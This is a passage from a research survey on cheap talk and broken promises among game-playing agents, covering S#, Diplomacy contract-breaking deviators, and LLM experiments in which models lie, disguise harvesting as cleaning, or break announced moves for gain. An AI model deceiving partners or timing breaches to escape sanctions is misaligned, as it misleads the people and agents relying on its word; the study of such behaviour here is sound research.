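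*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, interprets this as confirming the theory of cheap talk, and mentions a similar failure among self-interested agents in 2019. But the theory doesn't fully explain the failure, because Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender can still convey some information when interests differ moderately, and these agents could both gain by trading items they valued differently. Learning from scratch is another obstacle, since early messages are noise and the agents can easily settle into a babbling equilibrium. Cao and colleagues suspected that the lack of repeated play also mattered, because an agent with no memory of earlier negotiations cannot punish a partner whose messages didn't match its proposal.

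Selfish agents did exploit prosocial ones in another experiment, where one agent trained against a community of ten. With only the symbol channel open, a selfish agent won 97% to 100% of the maximum it could get from prosocial partners. This was probably because the partners were accepting splits they couldn't see, and their training gave them no reason to mind who got the items. Exploitation through language is a less likely explanation, because agents conveyed information in symbols in only one condition of that experiment, and there the agent facing the community was prosocial. Selfish agents that could see proposals did much better when they also knew their partners' identities. With one prosocial agent in the community, this knowledge raised the first mover's share from 81% to 96%.

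### An algorithm that listens less to unreliable partners

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) gave their algorithm a language instead of having it invent one. They started from S++, which had outperformed 24 other algorithms across many two-player games but failed to cooperate consistently with people. In an initial study, S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of rounds. The researchers then added a way to send and interpret messages and named the result S#.

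Before play begins, S# computes a set of strategies, called experts. Some offer a fair split and punish a partner who departs from it, others make an offer without punishing, and one is a simple reinforcement learner. S# also keeps an aspiration level, a running estimate of the payoff per round that it can achieve. At intervals it discards the experts that couldn't earn that much, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and moves its aspiration level towards what it earned.

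A partner's proposal can narrow the choice further. If the partner suggests that both cooperate, S# chooses from the experts that meet its aspiration level and whose plans fit the suggestion. If there are none, it ignores the suggestion. The partner's messages can therefore steer S# only towards strategies that already meet its aspiration level.

Crandall and colleagues saw that a partner could exploit this by proposing mutual cooperation in every round and defecting each time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, S# would keep accepting as long as its aspiration level was 3 or lower. They therefore made S# listen less often the more its partner failed to follow through on its own proposals. S# also stops talking when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, partly because announcing its plans truthfully makes it easier to exploit.

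The messages S# sends describe what its current expert is doing. If that expert is one that punishes, S# begins by stating the plan and a threat. It then praises the partner for complying and announces punishment if the partner profits from defecting. The punishment lasts until the partner has earned less than it would have by complying. After one defection against a cooperator, that takes two rounds, which leave the partner with 5+1+1 = 7 points instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. S# then tells the partner it is forgiven and renews the offer.

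In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against each other and against S#, without knowing which they faced. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, even though many of the people were unreliable. Crandall said in *Let's make a deal*, a BYU news article, that "about half of the humans lied at some point", and he told the news site Inverse that he meant they had failed to follow through on their own proposals. By design, S# could not lie. The researchers estimated that if people had kept their word and stuck with cooperation once it began, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# agents.

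So talk was valuable on balance in a population with plenty of liars. But the main measure was mutual cooperation, which doesn't show how much any individual liar gained at S#'s expense. People also had to choose their messages from the same menu as S#, which had 19 phrases according to the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*. That made proposals easy to compare with the moves that followed, and S# never had to interpret a novel excuse.

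### Making and breaking contracts in Diplomacy

The fullest study of broken promises among agents of this kind uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. A unit often needs another player's support to advance, so players negotiate before each turn. They then move simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents trained first to imitate human games and then by reinforcement. One neural network proposed moves and another estimated each player's chance of winning. The researchers froze both networks and added procedures for negotiating.

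They tried two protocols. In the Mutual Proposal protocol, two players can agree only on peace for the coming turn, meaning that neither attacks the other's units or supply centres. The agreement takes effect if both propose it. In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every move that two players will make next turn. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, and then selects one from all the contracts that involve it. Two players have a deal only if they select the same contract.

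An agent assesses a contract by simulating the next turn many times, with and without it. It proposes a peace contract if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract. For full contracts, it multiplies the two players' gains over what each could expect without a deal, and looks for the contract with the largest product. Lopsided contracts, which the other player would probably reject, score badly on this measure. The expected result without a deal accounts for the contracts each player might sign with others.

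When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated under Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and those that negotiated under Mutual Proposal won up to 56% more often. Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its moves as though it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will honour the contract and looks for the best response, which is often to break the contract. Both beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

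The Simple Deviator is an unusually clean test of the language channel. Without contracts, it and the honest negotiator choose moves the same way, so neither would have an advantage. Its extra wins must come from the agreements, which bind the honest player but not the deviator.

The honest agents had two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player that has broken one. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make that player lose. They choose moves that maximise their own chance of winning minus the deviator's, so they will reject a move that raises their own chance by two percentage points if it raises the deviator's by three. Refusing to deal greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and in some line-ups reversed it. Sanctions worked even better, and where Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning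 Agents.

These deviators broke contracts at the slightest advantage, so other players punished them early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from cheating is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned the two thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents.

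| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions thus made almost all the promises honest and nearly eliminated the profit from breaking them. In a seven-player game, an advantage of 1.7% adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of winning. The agent waited to break its promises until its rivals were already weak, so its high win rate after a breach doesn't show that cheating won those games. The timing also shows the limit of judging partners by their record, because a Learned Deviator's record is perfect until its promises become worthless. Cooperation between rational players fails in a similar way when they can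 foresee the last round.

The defence also depends on enough agents being willing to punish deviators. Punishing can hurt the punisher, and the harm grows with the number of deviators. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might begin to cheat or stop punishing. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system might help.

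These agents had an easier task than a language model has in one respect. A contract lists the permitted moves and every player sees the moves made, so a breach is beyond dispute. A Sanctioning Agent never forgives a breach, and the offender has no way to claim that it misunderstood or to promise to do better.

### How a learner stops believing

Reinforcement learning can produce distrust without anyone designing it. In the earlier game with a 70% chance of another round, a grim-trigger player benefited from believing a stranger's promise only if it was at least 27% likely to be honest. If partners keep a smaller share of their promises, an agent that believes them loses on average, and training makes it less likely to cooperate after hearing a promise. If partners keep a larger share, training makes the agent more likely to cooperate, so one trained among mostly honest partners will trust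 the first liar it meets.

This kind of learning takes a lot of experience. The selfish agents in Cao and colleagues' negotiations trained on 500,000 batches of 128 games, or 64 million games. The learning also doesn't happen during a game. When LOLA agents learned from sampled play, their policies changed only between games.

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so losing points to a lie does not permanently change its policy. It can still respond within the same game, because the broken promise and the defection are both in its prompt. How strongly it responds depends on its training, or on an instruction that serves the same purpose as S#'s listening rule. The Diplomacy agents show that frozen networks can defend themselves well if someone writes the rule for them. With neither such a rule nor notes from earlier games, the model is as likely to believe the same liar at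 the start of the next game as it was at the start of the last one.

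## Experiments in which one agent is told to lie

Researchers can study how a language model handles lies by instructing or programming one of its partners to lie. They then know from the start who the liar is, and they can run the same partner without messages as a control. The method can't show how often models lie without being told to.

### Permission to deceive, in pairs

Tirapongprasert and colleagues varied the instructions they gave Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Benevolent agents were told to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and to avoid deception, but to defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to care more about their own payoff, and that they could "consider how to mislead or deceive" the opponent if that served their interest. Neutral agents got neither set of instructions. The researchers recorded moves and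 messages, and separately probed the model's internal activations.

Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with 10% trembles. The deceptive instruction permits lying but doesn't require it, and agents given it had a lie rate of 84%, compared with 1.1% and 0% for the other two personas. The instruction also makes an agent selfish, so it differs from the neutral one in two ways. Testing a selfish agent without permission to deceive would have shown how much of the lying came from the permission.

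The prompt tells agents that messages go out before both players choose, but each agent actually writes its message after its move is fixed, and the partner reads it in the next round. A statement such as "I'm cooperating" therefore arrives together with the record of what the sender did. Farrell expected talk to be least credible when the sender has already chosen a move. The partner can also check many lies immediately, which it couldn't do with a promise made before the move.

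Honest agents benefited from the channel. When both players intend to cooperate, at least one tremble spoils 19% of rounds, or between five and six rounds out of 30, so a pair needs some way back from mutual defection. Without messages, agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09. With messages the figure was 0.22. If two players return independently, the chance that at least one of them cooperates in the next round rises from 17% to 39%. (If these rates count moves after trembles, the silent one is no higher than accidents alone would produce.)

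A liar could exploit the same readiness to try again. If a cooperator forgave a steady defector at these two rates, the gap between their payoffs, ignoring trembles, would be 0.45 points per round without messages and 1.10 with them. Messages would leave the victim worse off and raise the defector's average from 1.36 to 1.88 points, still well short of the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The real effect could be smaller, since an agent may forgive a known liar less readily than an honest partner.

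Tirapongprasert and his co-authors also modeled what would happen if successful personas spread through a population. They used replicator dynamics, in which a persona's share x of the population changes in proportion to

x × (the persona's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the two-player dilemma, deceptive agents died out because their partners could withhold cooperation from them specifically. The paper's matrix of average payoffs between personas isn't labeled as coming from games with or without messages. It fits only the population dynamics for games with messages, so it describes those games. On its own, the matrix can't show how much of a deceiver's payoff depended on messages.

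A strategy can exploit everyone it meets even while it is dying out. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of another round, always-defect beats grim trigger by 7.33 to 2.33. But two grim-trigger players earn 10 each, so defectors decline whenever grim-trigger players make up more than about 27% of the population. Even then, a grim-trigger player who meets a defector gets only 2.33.

### What one broken promise reveals

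In a pair, an agent could identify a liar like this one quickly if it kept count. Suppose the lie rate is the chance that a promise to cooperate is false. A liar's partner then sees a defection after a promise in two cases: the promise was false and the move went through, or the promise was true and a tremble flipped the move. The probability is

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.772.

For an honest agent with a lie rate of 1.1%, it is

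0.011 × 0.9 + 0.989 × 0.1 = 0.109.

A liar is therefore about 7 times as likely as an honest agent to appear to break a promise once, and about 50 times as likely to appear to do so twice in a row, provided that the lies and the trembles are independent from round to round. The cooperator's conclusion should also depend on how common liars are.

| Apparently broken promises | Odds in favor of "liar" from this evidence | Chance of a liar if 10% of partners lie | Chance of a liar if 50% do |
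|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 44% | 88% |
| 2 | 50 to 1 | 85% | 98% |

Trusting a stranger in the 70% game was worthwhile if the stranger was at least 27% likely to be honest. By that rough standard, a cooperator whose partners are mostly honest should overlook one apparently broken promise and stop trusting that partner after the second. If half of all partners lie, it should stop after the first.

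A liar who keeps some promises is harder to catch. An honest agent is about 3.9 times as likely as the 84% liar to be seen keeping a promise, so one broken and one kept promise together favor "liar" by less than 2 to 1. If an agent strictly alternated between breaking and keeping promises, the odds would reach about 20 to 1 after ten rounds. By then it would have collected five temptation payoffs from a partner that kept cooperating.

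The calculation also requires the tremble rate, which Gemma's prompt didn't give. An agent that guessed a rate of 30% would treat one broken promise as evidence of about 2 to 1, and would need three to reach the confidence that slightly more than one should have given it. Telling agents the true rate would be an easy improvement.

### A deceiver in the commons

Deception did much better in the four-player game of harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution. Harvesters split the crop equally, and cleaners get nothing. Pollution grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners hold it steady. The crop is full-size until pollution exceeds 15 units, then shrinks linearly, reaching zero at 100.

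In the earlier comparison with silence, messages widened one deceiver's lead over each of its three benevolent partners from 1.62 to 5.75 points per round. The deceiver gained 3.37 points, reaching 7.13. The benevolent agents lost 2.28 points in total, falling to 1.38 each, so about two thirds of the deceiver's gain matched their losses. The rest came from an increase in the total harvest from 10.18 to 11.27. The total also rose in groups with three neutral agents, from 10.01 to 11.50.

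The honest agents' cleaning explains most of this. Agents who shared the commons with a deceiver cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds without messages and 71% to 78% with them, depending on their persona. At the lower rate, three honest agents provide slightly fewer than two cleaners per round on average, so pollution slowly rises unless the deceiver sometimes cleans too. At the higher rate, they provide between 2.1 and 2.3, so the deceiver can harvest every round without damaging the crop.

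The deceiver also has the crop to itself more often with messages than without. If the three others choose independently, all of them clean in about 24% of rounds without messages and in 36% to 47% of rounds with messages.

The deceiver often misrepresented its behavior in its messages. It had made a first-person pledge to clean in 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, compared with 0.3% for benevolent agents and 0% for neutral ones. By a looser count, half of the deceiver's messages in harvest rounds disguised the harvest as cleaning, compared with 7% of the benevolent agents' and 11% of the neutral agents'. Benevolent agents openly admitted to harvesting in 75% of their messages in harvest rounds.

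These lies were fairly easy to check, because each prompt lists every agent's past moves by name above the latest messages. Tirapongprasert and his co-authors think the lies nevertheless served as an alibi and kept the other agents cleaning a commons that the deceiver was depleting.

That is plausible, but the honest agents were talking too, and may have encouraged one another to clean through their messages. The deceiver would then have benefited from their coordination even if no one believed what it wrote. The silent control can't separate these explanations, but a control that silenced only the deceiver could.

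Opening the channel made the cooperators easier to exploit, and they would have earned more without it, whether the lies or the honest messages caused the loss. But the remedy depends on which it was. If it was the lies, the agents need a reason to discount them. If it was the honest messages, catching the liar won't help unless the others also change how they divide the work.

### Why a pair can punish and a group struggles

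In a two-player dilemma, a cooperator who starts defecting against a steady defector cuts the defector's payoff from 5 to 1, raises its own from 0 to 1, and affects nobody else. In the commons, an agent who stops cleaning makes the crop worse for both the deceiver and the other honest agents, and no agent can exclude another from the harvest. *When Punishment Pays* similarly explains that reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups because members can't retaliate against one defector without further damaging the group's cooperation.

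The commons could have survived a short strike. Suppose pollution is at 15 units, the full crop is about 11.27 apples, and all four agents harvest for a round. Pollution rises to 23 and the crop shrinks by about 9%. Each agent gets around 2.5 apples, more than the benevolent agents' usual 1.38 but only about a third of the deceiver's usual 7.13. It would take about 11 such rounds to destroy the crop.

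Gemma could not have worked this out in advance, because the prompt describes pollution only in words. It also includes a warning that the apple supply collapses to zero for everyone if too few agents clean. An agent that took the warning seriously might well keep cleaning, and the benevolent agents also had instructions to care about the others' payoffs.

A strike also needs more than one cleaner to take part. If only one stops, the other two have to choose between doing more work and letting the crop decline. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, attribute the failure of reciprocal strategies in many group experiments with people to this kind of coordination problem. Reciprocators struggle to act together against a free rider, some end up worse off than others, and the inequality discourages them from cooperating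 later.

Tirapongprasert and his co-authors add that a public lie has no single victim. In the two-player game, the lie goes to one opponent, who is harmed by believing it and can check it. In the commons, everyone hears the lie and no particular player has to challenge it. The researchers call this the "anonymity of blame", although the liar was not anonymous.

One solution is to let group members retaliate against individuals. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), people in groups averaging 39 members contributed to a shared pot, then played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbors after each round. People cooperated less with neighbors who had contributed little. Low contributors gave more after both neighbors defected against them.

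Fines can also work, but they are expensive. Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* includes a public goods game in which a model can spend one token to take three from another player. In its experiments, talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. More contributions increase the group's total, so the loss presumably came from the fines. Fines also create their own free-rider problem, as *When Punishment Pays* points out, because each member would rather someone else paid to impose them.

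### A stag hunt in which lying earns nothing

Talk has appeared to help language models most in a game where they have no reason to lie. Madmoun and Lahlou had four models play a stag hunt in which everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and a player who hunts stag gets 0 if anyone hunts hare.

A player should hunt stag only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If they choose independently, each has to be at least 67% likely to hunt stag, which is a lot to assume about three strangers. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, their cooperation rate over three-round games was 0%. When each could broadcast a single word before choosing, it rose to 96.7%. (The abstract in the conference proceedings version of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM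 Agents* gives 48.3%, which is half the figure in the current version.)

The word "stag" appeared in 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. Groups of models from one family cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them.

In theory, talk should work well in this game. A promise to hunt stag is worth keeping if everyone believes it, because keeping it earns 10 points and breaking it earns 3. In Aumann's version, a player who hunts hare gains a point by persuading the other to hunt stag. In this version, a hare hunter gets 3 either way, so a selfish player gains nothing from a false promise.

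Madmoun and Lahlou report a similar jump, from 0% to 100%, for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in a four-player public goods game that multiplies contributions by four. Each player gets back exactly one token for every token they contribute, so a player loses nothing by contributing. This game, too, tests coordination more than trust in someone with a motive to cheat.

### What the others do after a betrayal

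*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) put a scripted liar into the same kind of stag hunt. The script broadcast "stag" and played hare in every round. The game had no trembles, and the prompt contained the full record of words, moves and payoffs, so a single betrayal was unmistakable.

Each game lasted five rounds, and each condition had 20 games. The table shows how often the players other than the liar hunted stag.

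| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One steady liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two steady liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar who hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost everyone believed the first message. More than half stopped cooperating after the first betrayal, but a substantial minority kept hunting the stag even though the group could no longer catch it. Cooperation also fell slightly without a liar, so betrayal doesn't explain quite all of the decline.

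The steady liar earned 3 points per round, the same as it would have earned by hunting hare in silence, so it gained nothing from its partners' trust. Those partners averaged 1.5 points, compared with 8.0 for players in groups with no liar. The experiment therefore measures how much harm a hostile player can do, and the liar's lead over its partners should not be read as a gain from lying.

The half-time liar didn't profit either, although El Mir and colleagues describe it as capturing the surplus from cooperation. It averaged 2.64 points and its partners averaged 2.37, an advantage of 11%. The uncertainty on each figure is more than 0.7 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. The liar's average was also less than the 3 points it could have earned by hunting hare every time.

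### Models that stop and models that carry on

The average combines two very different kinds of response. El Mir and colleagues counted how often each model, once betrayed, hunted hare in every remaining round. The first column comes from the original group of four, and the others from games with two and six players.

| Model | Four players | Two players | Six players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 13 of 13 | 9 of 9 | 17 of 17 |
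| DeepSeek | 19 of 19 | – | 15 of 17 |
| Qwen | 2 of 15 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama | 3 of 13 | – | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 5 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 8 of 14 |

In the original group, Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points per round against a steady liar, close to the average from one failed stag hunt followed by four hares. Qwen and Llama averaged 0.45. Stag always paid nothing in these games, so they hunted hare only about 15% of the time.

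Carrying on was also hopeless because Mixtral and DeepSeek always stopped cooperating for good after a betrayal. Every game had only one liar, so at least one of these two models was among the honest players. Even a liar who reformed in round two couldn't have restored cooperation across the group.

In the two-player version, Qwen's only partner was the liar, so it couldn't have kept cooperating for the sake of other honest players. It still never permanently stopped cooperating in 11 games. Here it behaved more like an unconditional cooperator than a conditional one.

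The models' written reasoning suggests that the messages had some effect on their choices. In round two, Mixtral noted that one player had said "stag" and hunted hare, predicted that it would do so again, and took the safe 3 points. In the fifth round of another game, Qwen observed that one player had consistently hunted hare, but gave more weight to the messages. It reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players", and hunted stag again.

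The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asks each agent to reason "based on the words you have seen", although it also supplies the history. Small choices like this could matter a good deal. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) notes that studies of repeated dilemmas rarely audit variations in persona format, game framing and the presentation of past moves together. Tirapongprasert and his co-authors' results also come from particular wordings of each persona, given to a single 12-billion-parameter model.

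GPT-4o shows how unstable these labels can be. In two other four-player groups, it stopped cooperating in all 27 games, and in 12 of them it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. With six players, it usually did not switch to hare permanently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently in 17 of 17 games in a group of four, but in only 8 of 14 in a group of six. In a separate experiment that restricted who could see whose messages, the difference between the two kinds of model disappeared when the prompt didn't mention the restriction.

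The games provide somewhat less evidence than their number suggests. El Mir and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes their replies nearly deterministic. Twenty games are therefore slight variations on a few situations, which differ mostly in who plays the liar. Most of the models also date from 2024.

El Mir and colleagues never tested the liar without messages, so they can't say how much of Qwen's and Llama's persistence was due to talk. In Madmoun and Lahlou's silent games, the same four models had a cooperation rate of 0%, which suggests that Qwen and Llama don't hunt stag unconditionally and that the cooperative messages kept them hunting it. But those games lasted three rounds, used a higher temperature and contained no scripted liar. Repeating the five-round game with the liar's moves unchanged but no messages would show how much the talk mattered.

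## Broken promises that nobody scripted

Researchers test whether models break promises without being told to. They give the models a game and a payoff to maximize, then compare what the models announce with what they do.

### Announcements assigned by the experimenters

The broadest count of broken promises comes from one-shot games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues told a model that it had publicly announced a certain move, listed the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual move. They wrote the announcements themselves, so all nine models faced the same ones, and they covered every distinct combination of announcements in six games with three to five players. The models departed from their announced moves 56.6% of the time, with averages from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

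Some departures hurt no one. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses 5 points unless at least one player volunteers. A volunteer gets 0, and a player who leaves it to someone else gets 1. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain a point without lowering anyone else's score. Shi and colleagues sort departures into four kinds, assuming that the other players do as they announced.

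| Kind | Player's own payoff | Group's outcome | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not get worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Gets worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Improves | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not improve | 19.3% |

For most models, the majority of departures were profitable and did not harm the group. Models took selfish opportunities about half as often as win-win ones. This may reflect some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity tend to arise in different games, so differences between the games may also explain the gap.

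The headline rate is probably weaker evidence of deception than it seems. In the public goods game, players can contribute anything from 0 to 5 tokens, and a selfish player contributes nothing. GPT-5 departed from 83% of its announcements, or five in six, which is exactly the rate for a player that always contributes nothing and ignores what it announced. In the diner's dilemma, where a table splits the bill equally, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each departed from half their announcements when there were three players. GPT-5's departures were all selfish and DeepSeek's were all altruistic, so GPT-5 was evidently ordering the expensive dish every time and DeepSeek the cheap one.

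Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. Most of this reasoning showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so some models may have noticed without mentioning it. The models also may not have treated their announcements as promises, because they hadn't chosen them.

### Plan, announcement, action

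The agents in *When Agents Lie* wrote their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, they planned privately, made public announcements one after another, and then acted. Shi and colleagues ran each condition 20 times, using GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick.

These agents were not told to deceive, but they were told to maximize their own outcome and to state separately what they planned to do and what they would say, which strongly suggested that the two could differ. In the prompts as printed, the only record of past rounds is the trust scores and short notes that each agent writes about the others, so an agent that takes poor notes has little to check a new promise against.

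The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were the same model. The figure in parentheses is the share of those breaches that the agent had already written into its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
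| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was honest in every game or dishonest in every game. Claude never broke a promise in the weakest-link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and a player gains nothing by doing less than the others. In seven of the seventeen groups that broke any promises, the private plan already included more than 90% of the breaches. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, which nearly always changed its plan after hearing from the others. A written plan is only text the model produced, and it may not reflect what drove the choice.

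Many of the broken promises benefited nobody. In the El Farol game, a player who goes to a bar earns 10 points if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 if more do, while a player who stays home earns 0. The Llama agents announced that they were going, presumably to keep the others away, and then nearly always stayed home. All five earned about 0, although two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

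The volunteer's dilemma shows how a win-win breach can go wrong. In the first round, 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents broke their announcements. The average payoff for both models was −5, which means nobody volunteered in any of the 20 games. Backing out is harmless when one player does it, but five copies of the same model are likely to back out together.

Some groups became more honest with experience, though not always by becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements and Claude broke 100%. By the tenth round, these rates had fallen to 5% and 8%. An average contribution of c tokens gives an average payoff of 5 + c/2 in this game. GPT's final payoff was 5.03, so its agents had stopped contributing and were admitting it. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents had gone from giving nothing to giving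 about 2.1 tokens each.

### A lone Llama at the table

The most striking case of exploitation comes from mixed groups in the diner's dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 points and costs 2, and the expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Switching to the expensive dish always gains a diner 3.8 points, because it adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill. The other four diners each lose 1.2 points.

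Shi and colleagues had one Llama agent play with four copies of another model. When Llama announced first, it averaged 0.82 points per round with four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama earned less when it announced last, after hearing the others, averaging 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents.

Their explanation is that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the majority announces that it will order the cheap dish, Llama relies on this and orders the cheap dish, but the majority orders the expensive one. If that is right, Llama is exploitable because of the language channel.

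The all-Llama groups don't fit this account. Their members kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each. An agent that took announcements as commitments would have expected the others to order the expensive dish and had no reason to order the cheap one itself. The Llamas also gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, where 1 means a player "will definitely defect/lie", yet they kept ordering the cheap dish. A simpler explanation is that Llama orders the cheap dish whatever anyone says, in which case a defector could exploit it just as well without sending any messages.

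The lone Llama often ordered the expensive dish, so that explanation isn't quite right either. Everyone pays the same share, so payoffs can differ only because of what each agent ate, and the expensive dish is worth 5 points more per round. The gap of 1.55 with GPT means that Llama ordered the cheap dish 31 percentage points more often than the GPT agents did. The total payoff at the table implies that the GPT agents almost never ordered it. By the same calculation, Llama ordered the cheap dish 52% of the time at the Claude table, and Claude almost never did.

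The appendix to *When Agents Lie* contains enough to work out how Llama responded to each announcement. It reports how often the majority broke its announcements, and how often Llama's order matched what a majority agent had announced. The majority almost always ordered expensive, so a broken announcement must have been a false promise to order cheap. Let a be the share of announcements that promised the cheap dish, c the share of rounds in which Llama ordered cheap, and x the share in which both happened. Llama's order then matches the announcement at the rate

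1 − a − c + 2x.

With GPT this rate is 0.52, a is 0.79 and c is 0.31, so x is also 0.31. With Claude the rate is 0.55, a is 0.14 and c is 0.52, so x is about 0.10.

| | With four GPT-5.2 agents | With four Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's announcements that were false | 79% | 14% |
| Llama ordered cheap, all rounds | 31% | 52% |
| Llama ordered cheap after hearing "cheap" | 39% | about 75% |
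| Llama ordered cheap after hearing "expensive" | about 0% | about 48% |

At the GPT table, Llama seems to have lost because it believed promises. Almost every time it ordered cheap, the GPT agents had promised to do the same and then broke the promise. Still, Llama went along with such promises only about four times in ten, and its average trust score for the GPT agents was no higher than 2 out of 5 in either half of the game.

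Llama lost far more at the Claude table, even though the Claude agents told the truth 86% of the time. They said they would order the expensive dish, and Llama still ordered the cheap one in about half of those cases. Only about a fifth of Llama's cheap orders followed a false promise, so lies explain little of this exploitation, which was the worst in the study.

These figures are averages over ten rounds, and they can't prove that the announcements caused Llama's choices. For example, Llama might have ordered cheap mainly in the early rounds, when the GPT agents happened to make more promises. Without a silent control, there is no way to tell how often Llama would have ordered cheap if nobody had said anything.

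The other diners' actions seem to matter at least as much as their words. When a single Claude agent joined four Llamas, it earned 5.99 per round and they earned 1.95 each. By the same arithmetic, the Llamas ordered cheap about 92% of the time. So Llama cooperated almost always when most of the table did, and a third to a half of the time when nobody else did. It is a conditional cooperator of a sort, but it withdraws too slowly to protect itself. The four Llamas had little to gain from retaliating, though, because against one steady defector they would get 1.8 points each if they all ordered cheap and 2 each if they all ordered expensive.

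One result in the appendix conflicts with this pattern. With two Llamas and three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 and the GPT agents only 1.53. Those payoffs would require the GPT agents to order cheap about 90% of the time, although they almost never did so when playing with one Llama that announced first. Either someone mislabeled the figures or the outcome depends heavily on which model is in which position.

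Payoff gaps in the other games also need careful interpretation. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 per round, while the Llamas earned 0.04. Claude went to the empty bar while the Llamas stayed home. This took nothing from them, so the gap reflects their own bad play rather than exploitation.

### The price of distrust

GPT and Claude never exploited each other in the diner's dilemma, because neither cooperated. In every mixed group, all the players ordered the expensive dish and earned within 0.01 of 2 points each, when they could have earned 3.

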